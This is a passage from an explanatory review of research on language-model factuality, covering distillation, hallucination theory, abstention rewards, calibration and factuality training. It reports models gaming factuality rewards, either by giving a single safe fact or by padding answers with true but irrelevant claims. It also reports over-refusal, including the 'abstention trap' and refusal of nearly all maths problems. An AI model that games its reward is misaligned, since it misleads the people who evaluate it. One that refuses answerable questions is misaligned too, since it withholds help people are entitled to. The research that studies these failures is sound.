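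Other methods called self-distillation can behave differently. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher sees the right answer in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher on answers that the student writes. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested SDFT on tool use and three sets of science questions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.0% on these tasks before training, 70.5% after standard fine-tuning and only 41.4% after SDFT. After SDFT on tool use, the model kept its average score on five general tests, at 66.0%, but its tool-use score fell. Zhu and colleagues propose a version in which the student trains on the reference answers instead. It averaged 71.1% on the new tasks and 64.8% on the general tests, compared with 64.0% on the general tests for standard fine-tuning.

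A teacher that is given the answer can also make a student too confident. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report drops of up to 40% in mathematical reasoning, which they attribute to students no longer expressing uncertainty as they work. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher is given nothing that the student isn't, so it may not have this effect, but they didn't test for it.

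### Distillation that slows the learning of facts

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, September 2026) seems at first to contradict the case for distillation. It studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model is trained on a smaller body of carefully chosen text. The student was an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers trained it on another 60 billion, using either the ordinary loss alone or an equal weighting of that loss and a loss for matching a teacher. The teacher was a separate, fully trained OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights.

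Distillation raised the student's average score on reasoning tests from 26.1% to 36.1%, but its factual recall ended at 29.0%, compared with 30.3% under the ordinary loss. When the researchers instead trained a new model with distillation from the start of pretraining, a moderate amount improved both reasoning and recall.

He and colleagues trace the difference to facts the teacher is uncertain about. They divided the facts in their tests into five groups by the entropy of the teacher's prediction. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group and 5% of those in the least certain. Most of the facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore ones for which the teacher's predictions helped least.

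On such facts, distillation weakens the push towards the right answer. If the student gives the right token a probability p, the ordinary loss pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p. With equal weights and a temperature of 1, distillation changes this to ½(1 − p) + ½(q − p), where q is the teacher's probability. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.9, the push is 0.93, close to the ordinary 0.98. If q is only 0.05, the push falls to about 0.5. The researchers measured the same drop to roughly half for the facts the teacher was least certain about.

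Kaplan and colleagues measure how well a model keeps old facts, while He and colleagues measure how quickly it learns new ones, so the two studies don't conflict. Self-distillation also slowed the learning of new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, especially at higher values of λ. But their model had time to catch up because it saw the same 16,000 questions dozens of times, whereas a model in mid-training may see a fact only a few times.

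The results after mid-training even fit the idea that distillation helps to preserve facts. He and colleagues put all their models through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, neither of which used distillation. Average recall fell from 30.3% to 27.5% in the ordinary model and from 29.0% to 27.4% in the distilled one, so the gap almost disappeared. With a 13-billion-weight teacher, the distilled model finished about one percentage point ahead.

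They also propose Switch Distillation to reduce the trade-off. The student learns to match the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most certain, and trains with the ordinary loss on the rest. With the 7-billion-weight teacher, this raised the reasoning score after mid-training to 44.7%, with recall at 29.3%. After the later training, recall was 28.2%, slightly above the ordinary model's 27.5%. The main experiments used only students with 1 billion weights. Nobody seems to have tried the switch in fine-tuning on new facts, where it might let a model learn them faster while still protecting the old ones.

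## Can training teach a model to answer only when it knows?

Protecting stored facts doesn't help with questions whose answers a model never learned. The best it can do with those is decline to answer or indicate how uncertain its answer is. Training can teach this to some extent. In the most detailed experiment so far, training greatly reduced two models' wrong answers on question sets they hadn't trained on, and reduced their right answers by a smaller proportion. But a model's confidence only partly separates right answers from wrong ones, so removing nearly all the errors would also remove many right answers.

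### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best response when a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge scores replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Letting a model search for information doesn't change the incentive, because a wrong guess still scores no lower than declining when the search fails.

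Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a confidence target, t. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, it earns more on average than declining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt − t + pt > 0. The two pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t.

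With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. One that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this target, which must be an error, because 2 points correspond to a target of two-thirds. With that penalty, a model that is 70% sure would gain by answering.

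They want test designers to state the target in each question's instructions. A single model can then do well at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. If the penalty were hidden, a model that answers readily would win when the penalty happened to be low, and one that often declines to answer would win when it was high. A tester can also ask the same questions with several targets and check whether the model's errors fall as the target rises.

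### Why a calibrated model must make things up

A model that declines to answer can also avoid a mathematical limit. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a pretrained model will produce some false statements if it makes statements as often as they occur in ordinary text. The proof concerns facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

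Suppose a fifth of the facts in new text of this kind are absent from the training text. If a model's output matches such text, a fifth of its statements must also be absent from the training text. The model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but the share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

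hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model's output departs from the frequencies in the text. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact and no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes a regularity condition, that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

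If half of all posts about lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunch posts it writes. The bound is useless for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, which makes the third term 300/364, or 0.82, and that probably exceeds the share of facts seen once. Kalai and colleagues' later theorem, which covers prompts and "I don't know" replies, replaces that term with 2/364, so it does apply to birthdays. Neither formula predicts a particular model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to fit exact coefficients to the earlier bound and found that they varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

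The proof gives no reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear several times in the training data, or about matters that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala expect most publications to be mentioned more than once, so invented citations need another explanation, perhaps the model's limited capacity.

"Calibrated" here describes how often a model makes a statement, not how confident it claims to be. A model that says "I don't know" wherever the training text would have given a fact no longer matches the text, so its miscalibration rises and the minimum hallucination rate falls. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a table and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. The theorem therefore limits only what pretraining can achieve by itself. It does not rule out reducing errors in later training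 by teaching the model to decline.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

The earliest of these methods, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), used supervised fine-tuning. It had a pretrained model answer every question in a training set once, then added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. It then fine-tuned the model on these examples with the ordinary loss. The unsure examples still contain the right answer, so this version also trains the model on facts it didn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues later found to be harmful. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer in the unsure examples.

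Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 3 to 13 billion weights on half the subjects in a dataset and tested them on the other half. They ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the share of right answers above each cut-off, a measure called average precision. It rises when a model is more accurate and also when its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons on the unseen subjects. The 13-billion-weight model's score on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, rose from 64.1% to 77.3%, but the 7-billion-weight model's fell from 78.1% to 74.6%. After R-Tuning, the models refused 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions, such as those about invented concepts, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These refusal rates are limited evidence, because a model that refused every question would score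 100%.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why the choice of examples matters. When a model can't learn the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce the loss by learning what such answers usually look like. They proposed that it later makes the same kind of "blind guess" whenever it is asked an unfamiliar question.

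One experiment tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four letters, and those of the model trained on the second approached an even split between B and C.

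In an experiment on TriviaQA, researchers labelled the training questions that were unfamiliar to the model "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained another model with just as many "I don't know" labels, but didn't tie them to unfamiliar questions. That model declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. So to teach a model when to decline, a developer has to pair refusals with the questions that particular model can't answer, rather than just add refusals to the training data.

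### Points for right, wrong and declined answers

Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model increasingly guessed at unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, and increasingly declined them when declining scored 0. This is to be expected, because a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When declining scores 0, answering has the higher expected score only above a confidence of 60%. The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour carries over to questions from other sources.

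Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a similar reward on other datasets. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, which sets the confidence target at 50%. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes replies that scored above the average more probable and the rest less probable.

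If a group contains one right answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, the average reward is −0.25, so training encourages the refusal. If it contains two right answers, one refusal and one wrong answer, the average is 0.25, so training discourages the refusal. The model therefore learns to decline a question when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones. A two-way reward gives refusals and wrong answers the same score, so it never favours a refusal over a wrong answer.

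The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had other language models grade the answers. They then tested them on three question sets that weren't used in training: NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the last two of which require combining several facts. This table gives average percentages for those three sets, without retrieval:

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: declined | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: declined |
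|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 29.5 | 55.9 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 65.8 | 14.1 |
| Two-way reward | 34.7 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 72.6 | 1.0 |
| R-Tuning | 17.9 | 31.5 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 84.0 |
| TruthRL | 28.4 | 21.9 | 49.7 | 16.5 | 14.3 | 69.1 |

Compared with the two-way reward, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by 66% and its right answers by 18%. Declining half the questions at random would have cut both by half, so the model had learned something about which questions it would get wrong. Qwen's wrong answers fell by 80% and its right answers by 37%. Neither model answered more questions correctly than before training, so in this test the gain came from withholding wrong answers.

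When Llama could use retrieval, it did give more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On CRAG itself, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and wrong ones fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. The two-way reward raised right answers further, to 60.3%, but 39.5% of answers were still wrong.

The trained models didn't always adjust their caution to harder questions. On MuSiQue without retrieval, Llama got 8.2% of questions right and 16% wrong. Under the scoring rule it was trained on, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

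Refusal training can carry over very differently to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depending on the method. Without refusal training, the model got 83% right and 16.3% wrong. After TruthRL it got 84.6% right, got 12.7% wrong and declined 2.7%. After R-Tuning it declined 91.3% and got only 2.4% right. Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning trained the model to reply only "I don't know" to any training question it had got wrong in all 256 attempts, which isn't quite the method Zhang and colleagues tested. The R-Tuning result still shows that a model can learn to refuse without learning when refusal makes sense.

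Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for declining. A reward of −0.5 lowers the confidence target to 25%, and one of +0.5 raises it to 75%. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval:

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

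They conclude that a reward of 0 for refusing is best, but their main score also gives refusals 0, which favours the model trained that way. If refusals earned half a point in the test too, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 replaced 6.1 percentage points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones with refusals. The model would therefore have answered about 63% of the newly declined questions correctly, which fits a rise from 50% to 75% in the confidence needed to answer. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the people who use the model.

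### When refusals take over

Several papers from 2026 report that fixed rewards of this kind can fail during training. In *KARL* (2026), groups containing only refusals and wrong answers dominated the early training signal. A refusal always scores above average in such a group, so the model soon refused almost every question and never recovered. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap".

Suppose a model gets a question right one time in ten. A group of eight replies will contain no right answer 43% of the time, and training on those groups can only encourage refusals. This is fine if the model will never learn the answer, but not if further training would have taught it how to find the answer. Once all eight replies are refusals, they have the same score, so none is above average and the reward stops changing the model.

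*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this collapse. According to its full title, training can lose the reward signal and the KL anchor, the penalty that normally pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, at the same time. The paper presents this as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because a scoring rule can favour the right behaviour even if training never reaches it.

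One remedy is to adjust the reward for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for search agents, which look things up before they reply. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Declining earns 1 − p, where p is the estimated chance that the agent will get that question right, minus a correction that changes when the agent declines too much or too little. Before the correction, if the agent has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns 0.8 points on average and declining earns 0.2. If the chance is 30%, answering earns 0.3 on average and declining earns 0.7. KARL also ties its reward to the model's current knowledge, while *TIAR* (2026) changes how much weight each sampled reply has in training.

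Developers may need only a fixed reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards of different sizes on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that always answers but also states its confidence can't fall into the abstention trap. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

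R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. With a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer earns only −0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

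The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Some other confidence scores have this problem even when combined with a reward for correctness. If a model gains 1 point for a right answer but loses −log q when right and −log(1 − q) when wrong, where q is its stated confidence, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, averages 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

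*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues that the reward should give correctness more weight than the confidence score. Damani and colleagues weight the two equally, so raising an answer's chance of being correct from 0 to 10% increases the average reward by only 0.01. With twice the weight on correctness, the increase would be 0.11.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including some on mathematics and general knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence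 than a wrong one.

| Measure | Original model | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

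The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it on other datasets, with little loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from training with the new reward. But the error on the other datasets still averaged 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is large.

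The model also gave about as many wrong answers to the HotpotQA questions as one trained only for correctness. The difference was the stated confidence that came with each answer, which a developer can use to decide which answers to show. The developer can choose the threshold after training instead of building it into the reward. How well this works depends on the AUROC, which stayed below 0.7 even though calibration on HotpotQA was excellent.

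### What declining costs

Yona and colleagues' argument centres on the gap between calibration and discrimination. A model that gives each of 100 answers a confidence of 60% and gets 60 right is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. It can avoid its 40 errors only by declining all 100 questions, which also loses the 60 right answers.

To estimate the cost in a more realistic case, they simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and declines when its confidence is too low. This table gives the share of right answers it loses when it declines often enough to reduce its errors to 5%:

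| AUROC | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

The first model's right answers would fall from 75 to 36 out of 100 questions. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

The result depends on whether the 5% is a share of all questions or of attempted answers. If it is a share of all questions, and the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a simple calculation gives nearly the same losses, 52% and 27%. The model with 36 right answers would then still give 5 wrong ones, so 12% of its attempted answers would be false. With the same curves, reducing errors to 5% of attempted answers would remove about 94% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and 46% at 0.85. These last two figures are very sensitive to the shape of the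 curves, but they suggest that a strict limit on errors could leave a model answering few questions.

TruthRL's results don't contradict this. If its models would otherwise have given the same answers as those trained with the two-way reward, and the bell-curve assumption holds, their refusals correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Those values are near the top of the range Yona and colleagues report. They may be too high, because a model can reach them partly by declining more often on the harder datasets.

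Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how many right answers a model keeps at each error rate. A method that reduces errors may only have made the model decline more often, which any developer could do by raising the confidence threshold. The method shows a real improvement only if the model keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

Yona and colleagues suspect that models lack the information needed to tell their correct answers from their errors almost perfectly. Classifiers that look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity often fail on new kinds of question, and models make some errors with high confidence. The opposing view is that the information is there and researchers need better ways to extract it. Yona and colleagues think this is worth pursuing, but doubt that a model has a single internal sign of truth that covers every obscure fact. Their evidence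 comes from current methods, so it doesn't prove that an AUROC of 0.95 is out of reach.

### Hedging instead of declining

They propose instead that the model answer but express its uncertainty. With what they call "faithful uncertainty", the wording should match how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. If it would give the same date nearly every time, it should state the date plainly, but if it would often give another, it should say something like "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure". In the example with 100 answers, the reader would still get the 60 right ones, along with a warning that applies to all 100.

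This aim differs from that of Damani and colleagues, whose reward compares confidence with the truth. Faithful uncertainty depends only on the model's own behaviour, so Yona and colleagues think it is achievable even if perfect discrimination isn't. A model trained this way would flag many confabulations, but not a misconception that it repeats every time. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can correct them.

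One objection is that the proposal reduces hallucinations partly by redefining the term to cover only confident errors. Whether it helps to add "I'm not sure" to the same false statements depends on what readers do with the warning. Someone who can check a date may prefer an uncertain answer to none, but a program may copy the date into a database without the warning.

Hedging does not remove the trade-off either. A reader who acts only on answers above a certain confidence will discard as many right ones as a model that declines to answer below the same threshold. But hedging lets each reader choose the threshold. A historian looking for leads might follow up an answer with a 30% chance of being right, while a pharmacist checking a dose would not. Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets offer a similar choice, but the user has to state the threshold before the model answers.

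People may also dislike constant hedging and see it as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that they are concerned with factual questions, not creative work, and that in a long text the model could flag only the doubtful date or line of code.

Training may be the harder problem. Models rarely express doubt after pretraining, so they need examples of it, but a fixed set of examples goes out of date as the model learns. Training a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned teaches it to report doubt it doesn't have. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues tried giving extra credit for declining questions that the model couldn't answer before training. The average score fell slightly, which they attribute to the list of those questions becoming outdated.

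A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of how consistent its answers are. Yona and colleagues support their proposal with earlier studies and a simulation, but don't train a model. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the model's stated confidence usually changed little when it assessed the same answer several times. But when it gave different answers to the same question, its confidences on unfamiliar datasets often added up to more than 100%, even though at most one of the answers could be right.

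## Do gains from factuality training carry over to new subjects and tasks?

Several training methods directly reward accurate statements, so that a model makes fewer false claims instead of only declining to answer more often. Their gains usually carry over to new people or topics when the task stays the same, but less reliably when the task changes. In one experiment, training two models on biographies made both less accurate on short factual questions. More recent reinforcement learning, with rewards based on web documents, reduced errors in both long texts and short answers, although the improvement on short answers came from declining to answer more often.

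### What can carry over

Suppose a developer trains a model to write accurate biographies. The easiest test of whether this accuracy carries over is to ask for biographies of people absent from the training data. A harder test keeps the form but changes the subject, for example by asking for a short essay on a disease. Other tests change the task to something like answering in three words, rejecting a question that rests on a mistake, or summarising a document. Only the training procedure can carry over to a larger model, because the trained weights belong to the original model.

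The facts in the training examples mostly can't carry over to new subjects. A biography of Tom Cruise contains nothing about the Panama Canal, so if training on biographies makes a model more accurate about the canal, the model must be drawing on what it learned in pretraining. But training can change which claims the model makes. It may state more of the facts it has learned and make fewer guesses, or it may make vague claims that are hard to get wrong. Counting right and wrong claims separately helps to distinguish these outcomes.

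### Preferring the more accurate of two texts

The early work trained models on pairs of texts. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama models with 7 billion weights write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. The models also answered six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, six times per question. GPT-3.5 split every text into separate claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia, as in FactScore. In each pair of texts written for the same prompt, the one with the higher share of supported claims was marked as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so there were up to 13,320 pairs for the 296 people.

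The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a preferred text A and a rejected text B is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Here π is the probability the model now gives to a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may drift. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. A can contain false claims as long as it is more accurate than B, so a text with 60% of its claims supported is preferred to one with 50%.

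A second version scored claims without a reference source. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model, and used the share that gave the most common answer as the claim's score. This favours claims on which the model is consistent, whether or not they are true.

The tests used 59 new people and 50 new conditions. This table gives the percentage of claims that were right for Llama 2:

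| Training | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| Preferences based on the model's consistency | 84.6 | 70.4 |

The consistency version was less dependable. It raised Llama 1's medical score only from 63.0% to 64.2%, and the model made slightly more false claims than before.

A model trained and tested with the same fact-checking method may score better without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check texts from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. These checkers rated 58.2% of claims in biographies as correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.6% after the Wikipedia-based training. For medical answers, the figures were 66.2% and 83.8%. The gain is therefore real for people and medical conditions that weren't in the training data. But Tian and colleagues seem to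 have trained a separate model for each subject, and they don't report how a model trained on biographies answered medical questions.

The gain was also smaller in a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already trained for conversation. The share of its claims that were correct rose from 74.8% to 83.1% in biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% in medical answers. The training also made texts plainer and less conversational, and some biographies then listed correct facts out of chronological order.

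### From biographies to other questions

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gains carry over. They trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 2,750 pairs of biographies each, using DPO and four related algorithms. They then tested the models on 44 new biographies, open-ended explanations of 100 topics, 946 short factual questions, and 986 questions with false premises, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, which went to Niels Bohr.

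The first two rows of this table show the percentage of claims that were correct, and the last two show the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Added facts" is the paper's own method, which adds training pairs about single facts.

| Test | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, DPO | Llama 2, added facts | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 91.9 | 90.7 |
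| Open-ended topics | 60.4 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 82.9 | 56.0 | 67.3 |
| Short questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 77.3 |

After DPO training on biographies alone, both models wrote better biographies of new people. They also improved by 2 or 3 points on open-ended topics, but with only 100 prompts, that could easily be chance. Both answered short questions less accurately than the original models, as did all eight models trained with the other four algorithms.

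The largest change was a 27-point fall in Llama 3's score for handling false premises. One possible reason is that every training prompt asked for a biography of a real person, so rejecting the request was never the better reply. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 started from a much lower score and improved.

Yuan and colleagues understate the problem by giving 8.47% as the largest drop. That figure matches the fall in Llama 3's average score across all four tests after training with an algorithm called RSO. On the false-premise test alone, the same training lowered Llama 3's score from 82.9% to 47.3%.

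They considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The training might have changed the models too little outside biographies, or it might have taught them something irrelevant, such as a habit of vague praise. To decide between these, they checked whether each token that a trained Llama 2 wrote had a different rank among the possible next tokens than it had in the original model. Such shifts were nearly three times as common in biographies as in explanations of open-ended topics, so they concluded that the training had changed the models too little outside biographies.

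A lack of change in the models' behaviour may well explain the results on open-ended topics, where the scores barely moved. It can't explain Llama 3's 27-point drop on false premises, because a drop that large means the model's behaviour did change.

The proposed remedy, APEFT, gives the model feedback on one fact at a time. ChatGPT broke the biographies into single facts, and the model repeatedly judged whether each was true. When its judgements conflicted, the correct one became the preferred answer and the incorrect one the rejected answer. Compared with training on biographies alone, adding 2,063 such pairs raised Llama 3's scores on false premises and short questions with every algorithm, but lowered the share of correct claims on open-ended topics each time.

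The pattern suggests that performance improves mainly on tasks that resemble the training. Judging whether a statement is true is more like spotting a false premise than writing several paragraphs. A control experiment also supports this. When the researchers replaced the single facts with short quiz questions from TriviaQA, accuracy on short questions was higher than with their own method in eight of ten comparisons.

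The headline gain of 3.45% is close to the average improvement over the original models, which is 3.4 points across both models and all five algorithms. But Llama 2 gained 5.8 points on average and Llama 3 only 1.0, and two of the algorithms lowered Llama 3's average. Llama 2's accuracy on short questions also fell sharply as the number of biography training pairs grew.

### Training on lists of names

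A developer can also start from an artificial task, chosen because a program can recognise every hallucination in it. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) gave two models, Orca and Vicuna, each with 13 billion weights, a list of random names and asked for, say, the first five that start with E. Any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination. The models gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time.

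The researchers trained the model on 100,000 such lists. They either updated all its weights or kept the weights fixed and learned a set of vectors placed after the system message (the general instructions at the start of every prompt). With either method, they could add a penalty for changing the model's output on 50,000 ordinary reading-comprehension prompts.

They then tested the models on three realistic tasks that require keeping to a supplied text: answering search queries from web passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. The change of task is large, but the new tasks test faithfulness to a source, not recall of facts about the world. GPT-4 judged whether each output contained claims that the text didn't support. The table gives the percentage of outputs with unsupported claims for models trained with the penalty.

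| Model | Search | Meetings | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca, learned instructions | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Orca, all weights | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna, original | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna, learned instructions | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna, all weights | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

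Orca's clinical reports improved by far more than chance would explain, but its gains on the other two tasks were only slightly larger than their standard errors. Jones and colleagues' claim that the method reduced hallucination for every task and model holds only if one picks the better kind of training each time. For Vicuna, learned instructions made meeting summaries worse, and training all the weights did not improve clinical reports.

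Training all of Orca's weights raised its average hallucination rate, even though the same training worked on the lists of names. The researchers suspect that the model learned accidental features of the artificial task. For example, correct answers to the name questions never contain a line break, so a model may learn to avoid line breaks. Asked for a list in a real task, it might write "The items are:" and stop. The penalty on ordinary prompts restored many of the missing line breaks. Without the penalty, training all of Vicuna's weights raised the average hallucination rate from 35.9% to 58.2%.

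### Rewards for long answers

The newer methods have the model write new answers throughout training and score each one, so the training data reflect its current mistakes. They also make it easier for the model to exploit a flaw in the score. For example, if the score is the share of claims that are true, an answer with a single safe fact scores higher than a detailed one with a few errors.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this happen and added two terms to the reward:

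R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web search results support. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 40 are supported. The first term, which measures accuracy, is 0.83 for the short answer and 0.78 for the long one. With λ at 0.1, the second term adds 0.18 and 0.37, so the long answer scores higher on the two terms combined.

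The third term deals with a different trick, which is padding an answer with detailed, accurate claims that don't address the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model trained in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration lawyer, then filled the rest of the answer with true facts about immigration law.

The researchers trained a model on 7,000 invented prompts and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. On average, the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. The tests cover many subjects, including biographies, which the training didn't focus on. They don't include questions that call for short answers, and one test set, LongFact, comes from the same source as examples the researchers used to generate the training prompts. The scores come from a slower version of the fact-checking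 system used in training, so they are weaker evidence than human checks would be.

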